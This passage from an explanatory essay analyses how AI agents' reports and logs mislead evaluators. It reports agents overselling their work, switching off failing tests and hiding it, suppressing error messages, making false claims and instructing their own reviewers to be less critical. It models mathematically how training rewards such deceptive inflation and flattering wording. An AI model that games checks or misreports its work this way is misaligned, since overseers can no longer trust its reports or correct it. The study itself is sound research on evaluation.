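The experiments so far used texts short enough for a judge to read quickly in full. Reviewing hours of an agent's work is harder. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described using AI reviewers for this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay mostly about agents overselling their work. When he told an AI to review work critically and not to trust existing descriptions of it, the AI gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. But he kept running into four problems.

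Write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had accomplished something it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact type of cheating involved. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that produced less critical reviews. A reviewer's assessment could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better.

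These are Greenblatt's own impressions, mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gives AIs very difficult, hard-to-check tasks and lets them run for a long time, which he expects makes such problems more common or more visible. It would take a controlled experiment to show how often reviewers fail in these ways. If the last problem is widespread, it is serious for training, because a reviewer's score would reward runs in which the AI cheated. His experience also suggests that naming a specific fault helps a reviewer more than a general request to be critical.

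### Whether a model judge is easier to correct

A model is much easier to test than a person in one respect, because it can grade each version of a report without having seen the other. A person who has read the plain report on the ten tests will remember it when reading the "deferred" version. Developers can also repeat the comparison on a model cheaply, as many times as they like. They need to repeat it for each new judge, since even the direction of a bias can change, as it did with padding.

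Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, but all eight typed decision models still showed a position bias. Asking such a model in both orders and averaging its two probabilities removes this bias, because each answer then appears once in each place. This doubles the number of queries, and it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three language models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of adversarial comparisons.

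Rewriting the grading instructions can also change verdicts that had nothing wrong with them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same ten questions with two sets of instructions that meant the same thing. For several questions, the majority verdict over repeated trials differed. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared and whether the verdict came before or after the explanation, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

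Huang had more success by removing the fixed options and having the models state their decisions in their own words. A second model then recorded each decision. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions largely matched the views that the same models had expressed on rating scales. This method prevents the wording and position of the options from influencing the judge's answer, but a flattering report that the judge has read can still influence it.

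A model judge that overrates a certain phrase may also overrate it in every report that contains it, whereas the errors of many different people partly cancel out. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because the two can agree on a grade when the same wording has misled them both. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how prone each prompt was to change a verdict, and the estimates for typed decision models and 2026 language models correlated at 0.95. They also cite a study in which language models repeated about 96% of the most confident errors made by Jev, one of the typed decision models.

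## What a favorable report earns when the evaluator cannot see the work

In most framing experiments, people and models had all the relevant facts, and only the wording changed. Someone who grades an agent's final message usually lacks some of the relevant facts and has to guess what happened. If the guess is too generous, the agent earns more than its work deserves, even if the evaluator isn't swayed by wording.

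Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when the evaluator cannot see the work. The evaluator in their model can be wrong about what happened but is otherwise more rational than real people, weighing every possibility by its probability and ignoring tone. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistically optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model.

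### Rating what probably happened

Let $s$ stand for everything that happens during a task and $G(s)$ for its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only some observations $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, which is the probability that the events $s'$ took place given those observations. The rating is the expected value under this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P_O(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')\Big]$$

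The sum multiplies the value of each thing that might have happened by the evaluator's probability for it, then adds the results. The average over $P_O$ in front of the sum matters only when the same events can produce different observations.

Take the agent with the ten failing tests, and suppose its work is worth 7 if it switched off no test, one point for each repair. If it switched one off, the work is worth 4, because a hidden fault can do more damage than a test that visibly fails. The agent did switch one off, but it writes only "I repaired seven tests. Two still fail." The developer doesn't do the sum and is 80% confident that no test is off. The rating is then

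$$0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 4 = 6.4$$

Lang and colleagues measure such mistakes with an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Here the work is worth 4, so the overestimation error is 2.4 and the underestimation error is zero. If the agent had left every test on and written the same two sentences, the work would be worth 7 and the developer would underestimate it by 0.6. If a program is worth 1 when correct and 0 when incorrect, and the evaluator always gives a firm verdict, the overestimation error is 1 when the evaluator accepts an incorrect program and zero otherwise.

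The two errors cancel out if the developer's 80% is accurate. Out of ten such reports, two hide a switched-off test and earn 2.4 points too much each, while the other eight earn 0.6 points too little each, so the excess and the shortfall both total 4.8 points. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if evaluators know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly, the average rating equals the average true value.

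They consider that case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to maintain. An agent that has switched off a test earns 6.4 by keeping quiet and 4 by admitting it, even if the developer's ratings are right on average. As the policy learns to switch off tests and keep quiet, the 80% estimate becomes too high. A reward model fitted to the earlier comparisons will still give the silent report 6.4 until the developer collects new comparisons.

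### Inflated work and costly proof

Developers want the policy $\pi$ whose work has the highest average true value, which Lang and colleagues write as $J(\pi)$. But the reward model learns from comparisons that depend on what the evaluators saw, and standard RLHF treats those comparisons as if the evaluators had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same observations, then even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the evaluators' rating, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true value, $G$. Training therefore favors the policy with the highest average rating, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Direct preference optimization has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

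A policy can gain ratings at the expense of true value by making evaluators overestimate it more. Lang and colleagues say that a policy $\pi$ shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, if

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The bars mean averages over everything the policy does. This definition makes no mention of intention.

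A policy can also gain by spending effort on proving how good its work is. It shows *overjustification* if

$$\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Evaluators underestimate such a policy less, but it does worse work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the advisor learns more about the work but has no time left to help.

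Their main result, Theorem 4.5, is that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong. It has three conditions:

- The same events always produce the same observations.
- The truly best policy, $\pi^*$, does not also get the highest average rating.
- The policy with the highest average rating, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$, is not also truly best.

Then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

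The proof is short. An evaluator can't overestimate and underestimate the same piece of work, so one of the two errors is always zero, and $E^+ - E^-$ equals the rating minus the true value. Averaged over a policy's work, this gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ does not lower the average rating but does lower the average true value, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side can grow only if evaluators overestimate more or underestimate less. The theorem does not give the size of the change, which depends on the task and on what evaluators believe.

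### An installer that hides its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent meant to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. If the agent tries to install CUDA normally, the log shows whether it succeeded. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. Or it can stop after installing the driver, which leaves the same log as a hidden failure.

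The table gives the values when the evaluator dislikes a hidden failure slightly more than an open one (a penalty of 1) and thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure.

| What happened after the driver | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | An error | −4 | −4 |
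| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Agent did not try | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that logs everything averages 3.5 in both true value and rating. An agent that hides errors averages 3 in true value but 4.5 in rating, so training selects it. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. A success looks the same whether or not the agent hides errors, but hiding them makes a failure look as if the agent might not have tried.

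More suspicion would help in this case. If $r$ is the penalty for hiding a failure, hiding stops earning higher ratings once the evaluator puts the probability that an empty log hides a failure above $5/(5+r)$. That threshold is about 83% with a penalty of 1 and 50% with a penalty of 5.

But suspicion can also make things worse. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure rates this choice at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging averages −2.5 in both value and rating, so training selects an attempt that usually fails. Choosing it only because it proves the agent is hiding nothing is called overjustification.

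In a second example, an agent is supposed to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log normally shows no output for NumPy when it installs correctly. If the evaluator is 90% confident that no output means success, the agent can skip this step, and training selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, training selects an agent that prints a long log the evaluator would rather not read.

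Lang and colleagues also ran this training with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the policy changed exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy example it did so with four exceptions. The results confirm the mathematics but are not evidence about how real people read logs.

Another of their examples, which fits the ten tests well, shows that sometimes even a clever evaluator cannot choose ratings that lead to the best policy. Suppose the evaluator sees only whether a test shows up as failing. The agent can leave the test alone, and it will fail. It can switch the test off, so that no failure appears. Or it can try a real repair, which usually works. If the evaluator rates "no failure" above "failure", switching the test off does best, because it hides the failure every time. If the evaluator rates "failure" higher, leaving the test alone does best. No choice of ratings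 makes the real repair the best option, so the evaluator needs to see more.

Lang and colleagues also explore a remedy that models the evaluator's beliefs during training, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believes.

### When the agent writes the report

The logs in these examples come from the software, and the agent can only suppress or lengthen them. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out the case where an AI tells people how its actions turned out, such as a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. In their model, observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on what the agent does or says.

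A simple extension, which is not part of their paper, covers this case. Let $m$ be the agent's report and $o$ whatever else the evaluator sees. The evaluator now forms a belief from both, and may also respond to the wording itself:

$$\text{rating} = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o, m)}\big[G(s')\big] + w(m)$$

The first term is the expected value of the work given the report. The second, $w(m)$, is the number of points that the wording adds or takes away once the evaluator's beliefs about the facts are settled. Subtracting the true value shows how far the rating is off:

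$$\text{rating} - G(s) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o, m)}\big[G(s')\big] - G(s)\Big) + w(m)$$

The part in brackets comes from missing information, so more information can shrink it to zero. The response to wording can remain even when the evaluator knows everything.

The next table applies this to the agent that switched off a test and did work worth 4. The figures for belief and wording are invented, apart from the 80% used above. They are based on the assumptions that a favorable phrase adds half a point and that "deferred" leaves the developer unsure whether the test still runs.

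| Report | Confidence that no test is off | Expected value | Response to wording | Rating | Rating after checking the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain ("Seven of ten repaired, up from none") | 0% | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Deferred | 50% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Left out | 80% | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 | 4 |

Checking the tests removes all of the advantage of leaving the fact out, but only part of the advantage of calling the test "deferred". It doesn't affect the gain report, where nothing was hidden. A real developer who caught the omission might also mark the agent down for it, making the response to that report negative.

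The effects of missing information and of presentation call for different evidence. Xu and colleagues' finding that far fewer questions could be answered from agents' reports than from the full records is evidence about missing information. The boxcar experiment comes closer to measuring the response to presentation, because order changed the philosophers' ratings even though they had all the relevant facts. So a developer who gives evaluators the complete record should expect more accurate ratings, but favorable wording may still influence them.

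It is not always clear which term an effect belongs to. If a reader correctly infers something about the work from the phrase "seven repaired", that effect belongs in the first term. To isolate the response to wording, an experimenter has to give evaluators the facts separately and check that both groups believe the same things about what happened.

The algebra behind Theorem 4.5 still works for this longer formula if the report counts as part of what happened, because the proof only subtracts true value from rating and doesn't depend on why the rating was given. But the theorem's conditions may fail. If the developer cares only about the software, an agent that does the best possible work and describes it too favorably still has the highest true value, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The penalty $r$ in the CUDA example prevents this, since without it an open failure and a hidden one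 are equally bad. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, the flattering agent meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to an agent that does the same work and describes it plainly, as long as evaluators overrate the flattering agent more.

### Reading silence as the worst case

Economists have studied a similar problem, with a seller in place of the agent and a buyer in place of the evaluator. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, concluded that a seller who knows a product is poor cannot profit by saying nothing if the buyer is rational.

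His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. The buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but is not allowed to lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and does best to state the true number.

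Grossman's argument holds even for a seller with no competitors and no reputation to protect. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) also concluded that, in equilibrium, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to the product.

A developer could read agents' reports in the same way. If an agent reports "I repaired seven tests. Two still fail" without mentioning whether it switched off a test, the developer assumes that it did and gives it 4. An agent that left every test on therefore has a reason to say so, because it then gets 7. An agent that switched a test off gets 4 whether it admits this or not, so the gain of 2.4 disappears.

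The same rule defeats some paltering. A developer who reads "The test suite now shows only two failures" and assumes the worst it allows will not give credit for eight repairs. But the rule does not change how readers respond to wording. The gain report discloses everything, so a skeptical reader has no missing information to assume the worst about, and the report can still earn its extra half point.

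Assuming the worst works best for facts that an honest agent can easily state and the evaluator can easily check, such as whether a test still runs. Grossman's seller can easily show the number of apples. In the CUDA example, suspicion instead led the agent to attempt a hopeless installation, because if it had stopped after the driver, it would have had no easy way to show that it was not hiding a failure. It is also much harder to establish whether an agent noticed a security problem and ignored it than whether a test still runs.

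### Why silence can still pay

Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, because buyers can verify any claim afterwards at no cost and hold the seller to it. An AI agent, however, can write "I switched off no tests" when it did switch some off. If nobody checks, this false sentence earns 7, so an evaluator who treats silence with suspicion gives the agent a reason to make a false claim instead of leaving the fact out. Smyth and colleagues found both omissions and false claims in reports from agents that had not read all their files.

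He also assumes that disclosure takes no time or effort, which is reasonable for the number of apples in a box. An agent that has run two hundred commands could disclose thousands of facts, and a report containing all of them would be as long as the record it is supposed to summarize. A developer who assumed the worst about every missing fact would give every short report a very low rating. Assuming the worst is practical only for a few facts that the agent knows it must report.

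The argument also depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has counted the apples. In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye examined what happens without this condition. If some people stay silent because they have nothing to disclose, others can stay silent to hide bad news, and an outsider can't tell them apart. An agent that doesn't mention that a test never ran may be hiding it, or may not have noticed that a change to a settings file stopped the test.

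Suppose that 80 of every 100 runs leave all the tests on and 20 leave one off, and that the agent knows which has happened in 90% of both groups. In 72 runs it knows that every test is on and says so. In 18 it knows that one is off and keeps quiet. In the other 10 it doesn't know and says nothing either, and in 8 of these every test is in fact on. The developer therefore sees 28 silent reports, 8 of them from runs with every test on, and should rate each one at

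$$\frac{8 \times 7 + 20 \times 4}{28} \approx 4.86$$

An agent that knowingly hides the switched-off test still gains about 0.86 over admitting it. This is much less than 2.4, but the agent gains it even though the developer has made no mistake. The rating is correct on average for silent reports, and lowering it to 4 would be unfair to the agents that had every test on but did not know it.

Real people may be less skeptical than even this developer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a game in which a sender holds private information and decides whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate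 on average.

People who grade agents' reports rarely get repeated feedback. They learn that a report left something out only if someone checks the record, which they were reading the report to avoid. The policy, by contrast, gets a score for every report it writes during training. Like the senders, it can come to withhold bad news, but it doesn't need to form any expectation about the evaluator to do so, because reports that omit bad news score higher.

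## How selection for approval enlarges a small effect of wording

An agent that writes a single report may or may not use a phrase that raters like. Training compares many reports and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so finding such phrases depends much less on luck. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in best-of-$n$ selection, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. The developer samples $n$ outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one.

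### The best of many wordings

Suppose the agent with the ten failing tests finishes its work and writes $n$ reports on it. The reports all cover the same conduct, so only the wording can change the rating. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so that about two-thirds of them fall within 0.3 points of the average.

To find how far the best report stands above the average, measure each rating in standard deviations from the average. The highest of $n$ ratings is below some value $x$ only if all of them are, and this has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single rating is below $x$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest rating, and averaging $x$ over that density gives its expected value:

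$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a formula that also covers the second-highest draw, the third and so on. A University of Washington table gives $m_{10}$ as 1.54, and numerical integration gives 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$. *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) gives the approximation $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$, which yields 2.49 and 3.22 for the same two values of $n$.

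Multiplying by 0.3 gives an expected gain of about 0.46 points for the best of 10 reports, 0.75 for the best of 100 and 0.97 for the best of 1,000. The whole gain comes from wording, because the agent repaired the same seven tests in every version. The gain grows slowly with the number of reports, and doubling the gain from 100 reports would take about two million reports.

These figures assume that the wordings are independent, that their effects follow a bell curve and that the ratings contain no random noise. Reports from one model tend to resemble each other, so their wordings are not independent. If three-quarters of the variance is common to all the reports on a task, the spread among them falls to 0.15 points and the gain halves. Noise also reduces the gain. If it moves ratings as much as wording does, half the lead of the best-rated of 100 reports comes from noise, and wording contributes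 0.53 points instead of 0.75. The bell curve is least believable for very large $n$, because it has no upper limit and the number of ways to say the same thing is limited.

### When the work varies too

If the agent attempts the whole task $n$ times, the work varies as well as the report. Suppose differences in conduct make ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of wording. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.04$, and the best of 100 attempts scores about 2.62 points above the average.

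Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for splitting such a gain. If a score is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, each part contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance. The share that comes from wording is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^2}{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 8\%$$

Wording therefore contributes 0.22 points and better work contributes 2.40. If wording had no effect on ratings, the chosen attempt's conduct would have been 2.51 points better than average, so the raters' preference for certain phrases lowers the real quality of the chosen attempt by about 0.11 points.

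Wording's share is small here because the shares depend on the squares of the standard deviations. For the same reason, its share is larger when attempts differ little in quality. The table shows the best of 100 attempts, with the effect of wording held at 0.3.

| Standard deviation due to conduct | Total gain | From conduct | From wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.62 | 2.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
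| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Selection favors wording most when better work is impossible or takes too long. If the agent can fix seven of the ten failing tests but cannot find the faults behind the other three, a hundred attempts will fail in much the same way, but the reports on them will differ. If a real repair takes an hour of computing and the agent has ten minutes, few attempts will contain one, while better wording takes almost no time. Training probably also makes wording matter more over time. As the agent learns to do the best work it can, its attempts become more alike, and more of the remaining difference in score comes from the reports.

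The left-hand column includes only the differences in conduct that affect the rating. An evaluator who reads only the final message may barely notice whether the work was good, so attempts that differ by a full point in quality might differ by only 0.1 in their ratings. Most of the gain then comes from wording, even though better work was available.

### From picking reports to training a policy

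Reinforcement learning changes how likely the policy is to write each report. Researchers measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each of the trained policy's outputs, then average over all outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-$n$ selection has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 nats for $n = 100$.

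Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on what any method can gain for a given divergence $K$. If the values of the possible outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for every positive number $t$

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $K = 3.6$ nats, the limit is 0.81 points, and the best of 100 reports already gets 0.75. A better algorithm could therefore gain little more from wording without moving the policy further. But reinforcement learning can move it much further, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. At 50 nats the limit would be 3 points, and best-of-$n$ selection would need about $10^{22}$ reports to move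 the policy that far. This limit assumes that wording effects still follow a bell curve at such distances, which they may not.

Training can also turn small preferences into habits. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes training that maximizes the score minus a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal trained model gives each output its starting probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. Here $r$ is the output's score, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

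Suppose the agent writes "deferred" in 10% of its reports, and that these reports score 0.3 points higher than the others but have the same spread of scores. Training then multiplies the odds of "deferred" by $e^{0.3\beta}$. Even though the raters' preference for the word grows no stronger, the agent will write it in 13% of reports if $\beta$ is 1, 69% if $\beta$ is 10 and 98% if $\beta$ is 20.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's outputs. To see how often this happens, they had a model answer many questions. For each question, it wrote 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and they scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions,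 the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

The same pressure would make plain reports more common if raters preferred them, so selection does not inherently favor flattery. But a higher average score does not guarantee that plain reports will become more common. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimization is strong, a few outputs with extremely high scores can reverse the direction, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives them so much weight. A reward model that usually marks down "deferred" but occasionally gives it an extremely high score could still make the word more common.

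### The over-optimization curves

In the bell-curve calculation, more selection always improves the work, though by less than the ratings suggest. Real training can make the work worse. Gao and colleagues measured this decline, known as over-optimization, on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the source of truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices between pairs of outputs, then optimized the policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

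With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ for the change in gold score since the start, the results fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises early on, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty in the last example, sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also gave better gold scores.

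One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single question are erratic, and for this one the gold score recovered at still larger $n$. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

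Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, since it would only slow the improvement. They attribute the decline mostly to features whose relationship to quality changes outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison the proxy learned from, it will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

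Later work has largely confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, and that correcting for length did not remove the decline and might have worsened it. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the pattern consistent across methods and model sizes.

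Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. In their main revision, Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further divergence brings no more gain and only risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation, even when noise reversed a third of the labels, although plain $\log M$ did almost as well with the smallest proxies. They have not tested it on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

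The gold model stands in for the raters, so these curves describe the gap between the training score and the human rating, but not the gap between the human rating and true quality. They therefore don't measure how far a favorable report can mislead people. Gao and colleagues name the omission of the second gap as the main limitation of their work.

It also weakens the common remedy of collecting new comparisons during training and fitting a new reward model to them. In Gao and colleagues' formula, $k$ rounds of this add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, so each further round helps less. New comparisons can correct errors that only the old reward model made, but not a taste that the raters share.

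### Average wordings and chosen wordings

Framing had a small effect in the experiments on moral judgment, with a corrected average of $d = 0.22$. (This $d$ is Cohen's measure, not the distance in the curves above.) Training could produce a larger effect because it keeps whichever wordings work best, whereas the researchers wrote theirs in advance.

We can roughly estimate the difference by treating the two wordings in a typical experiment as random draws from all the ways of describing a case. Two draws from a bell curve differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so an average difference of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.195. The best of 100 wordings would beat an average wording by 0.49, and the best of 1,000 by 0.63.

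These figures may be too high, because researchers usually pick opposite wordings on purpose and random ones probably differ less. The ratio of 0.49 to 0.22 would still be the same. As long as the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 100 wordings beats an average one by more than twice the typical difference between two wordings, however large that difference is. The effect of a chosen wording can therefore be larger than the average effect of arbitrary ones.

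The skeptic's objection holds for tasks where attempts differ widely in quality and the evaluator can see the difference. Wording may account for less than a tenth of the effect of selection on those tasks, as in the first row of the table. The objection fails when every attempt looks about equally good.

### What holds amplification back

A rating scale limits how much wording can raise a score. If the plain report already averages 6.5 on a seven-point scale, no wording can add more than half a point. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such limit on its scores. But a three-point lead already means that raters should pick the higher-scoring report 95% of the time, so their choices contain little information about larger leads, and the model is mostly extrapolating when it assigns them.

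Penalties on KL divergence limit how far the policy can move in any direction, so they reduce the gain from better phrases as well as from better repairs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Raters also differ, and a reward model fitted to all their choices learns only the part of a preference that they share. If half of them give "deferred" 0.3 points too many and the other half 0.3 points too few, the errors will roughly cancel and the model will learn almost nothing about the word. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes one way raters could come to share a preference, which is that working conditions might systematically shift their state of mind. If long shifts made everyone impatient,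 for example, the whole group might start to favor reports with a quick, reassuring opening.

Finally, a policy can exploit a weakness only after the reward model has learned it. A report containing a phrase worth 0.3 points on the reward model's scale wins about 57% of comparisons with otherwise equal reports. An 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 350 such comparisons. Real pairs of reports differ in many other ways, so the true number is larger, and Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons of all kinds. The need for so many comparisons protects against weaknesses for rare phrases more than against a general liking for confidence, which can show up in almost every comparison. It offers no protection when the developer uses a general-purpose language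 model as the judge, because the judge's existing biases then affect the score directly.

### Experiments that keep the work fixed

A direct test would optimize an agent's final reports for higher human ratings while keeping its conduct the same. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that model judges accepted more failed tasks as successes when only the agent's stated reasoning was reworded. However, the rewording followed set strategies and did not involve a search for the wording that scored best.

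The closest designs come from research on AI peer review, where a finished scientific paper replaces the agent's work. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), one language model paraphrases a passage, such as the abstract, in several ways, and another scores the paper with each version. The first model then uses the versions and their scores to write new ones that should score higher without changing the meaning. This is best-of-$n$ selection with feedback between rounds. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) uses a similar procedure and also tests whether text optimized for one set of review instructions does better under two others.

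*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) varies five features of a paper's wording, one at a time and together, including how assertively the paper states its novelty and how prominently it displays its contributions. The study rewrites papers to push each feature in opposite directions, and in some conditions it repeats the rewriting or uses a reviewer's comments to guide it.

The same design would work for agents' reports. Researchers could freeze the record of a finished task, have a model rewrite the final message repeatedly, and check that every version states the same facts. People who had not seen the earlier versions would rate the selected ones. Plotting those ratings against the number of versions tried would show whether the gain follows the curve from 0.46 to 0.97 or levels off sooner. In existing experiments with human evaluators, such as the one by Wen and colleagues,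 the models being trained could change their answers as well as their wording.

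## The experiments on approval rising without correctness, and the dispute over them

If selection can raise ratings through presentation alone, then training should sometimes win more approval without making the work better. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this with human evaluators. They trained small language models and paid 45 people to judge the models' output from before and after training. They presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. At ICLR in 2026, three other researchers argued that faults in the training setup had produced much of the reported effect.

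### Three minutes for a long story

Half of the experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each question originally had four possible answers, but Wen and colleagues kept only the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one of the two and argue for it.

An evaluator then saw the question, both answers, the model's argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads roughly 700 words in that time, perhaps a fifth of the passage. Evaluators could look up a quotation or skim for a name, but most had to rely on the argument for much of what happened in the story.

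The other half was the programming task, which used APPS, a collection of difficult problems. The evaluators had ten minutes with each program and could write their own tests and run the program on them.

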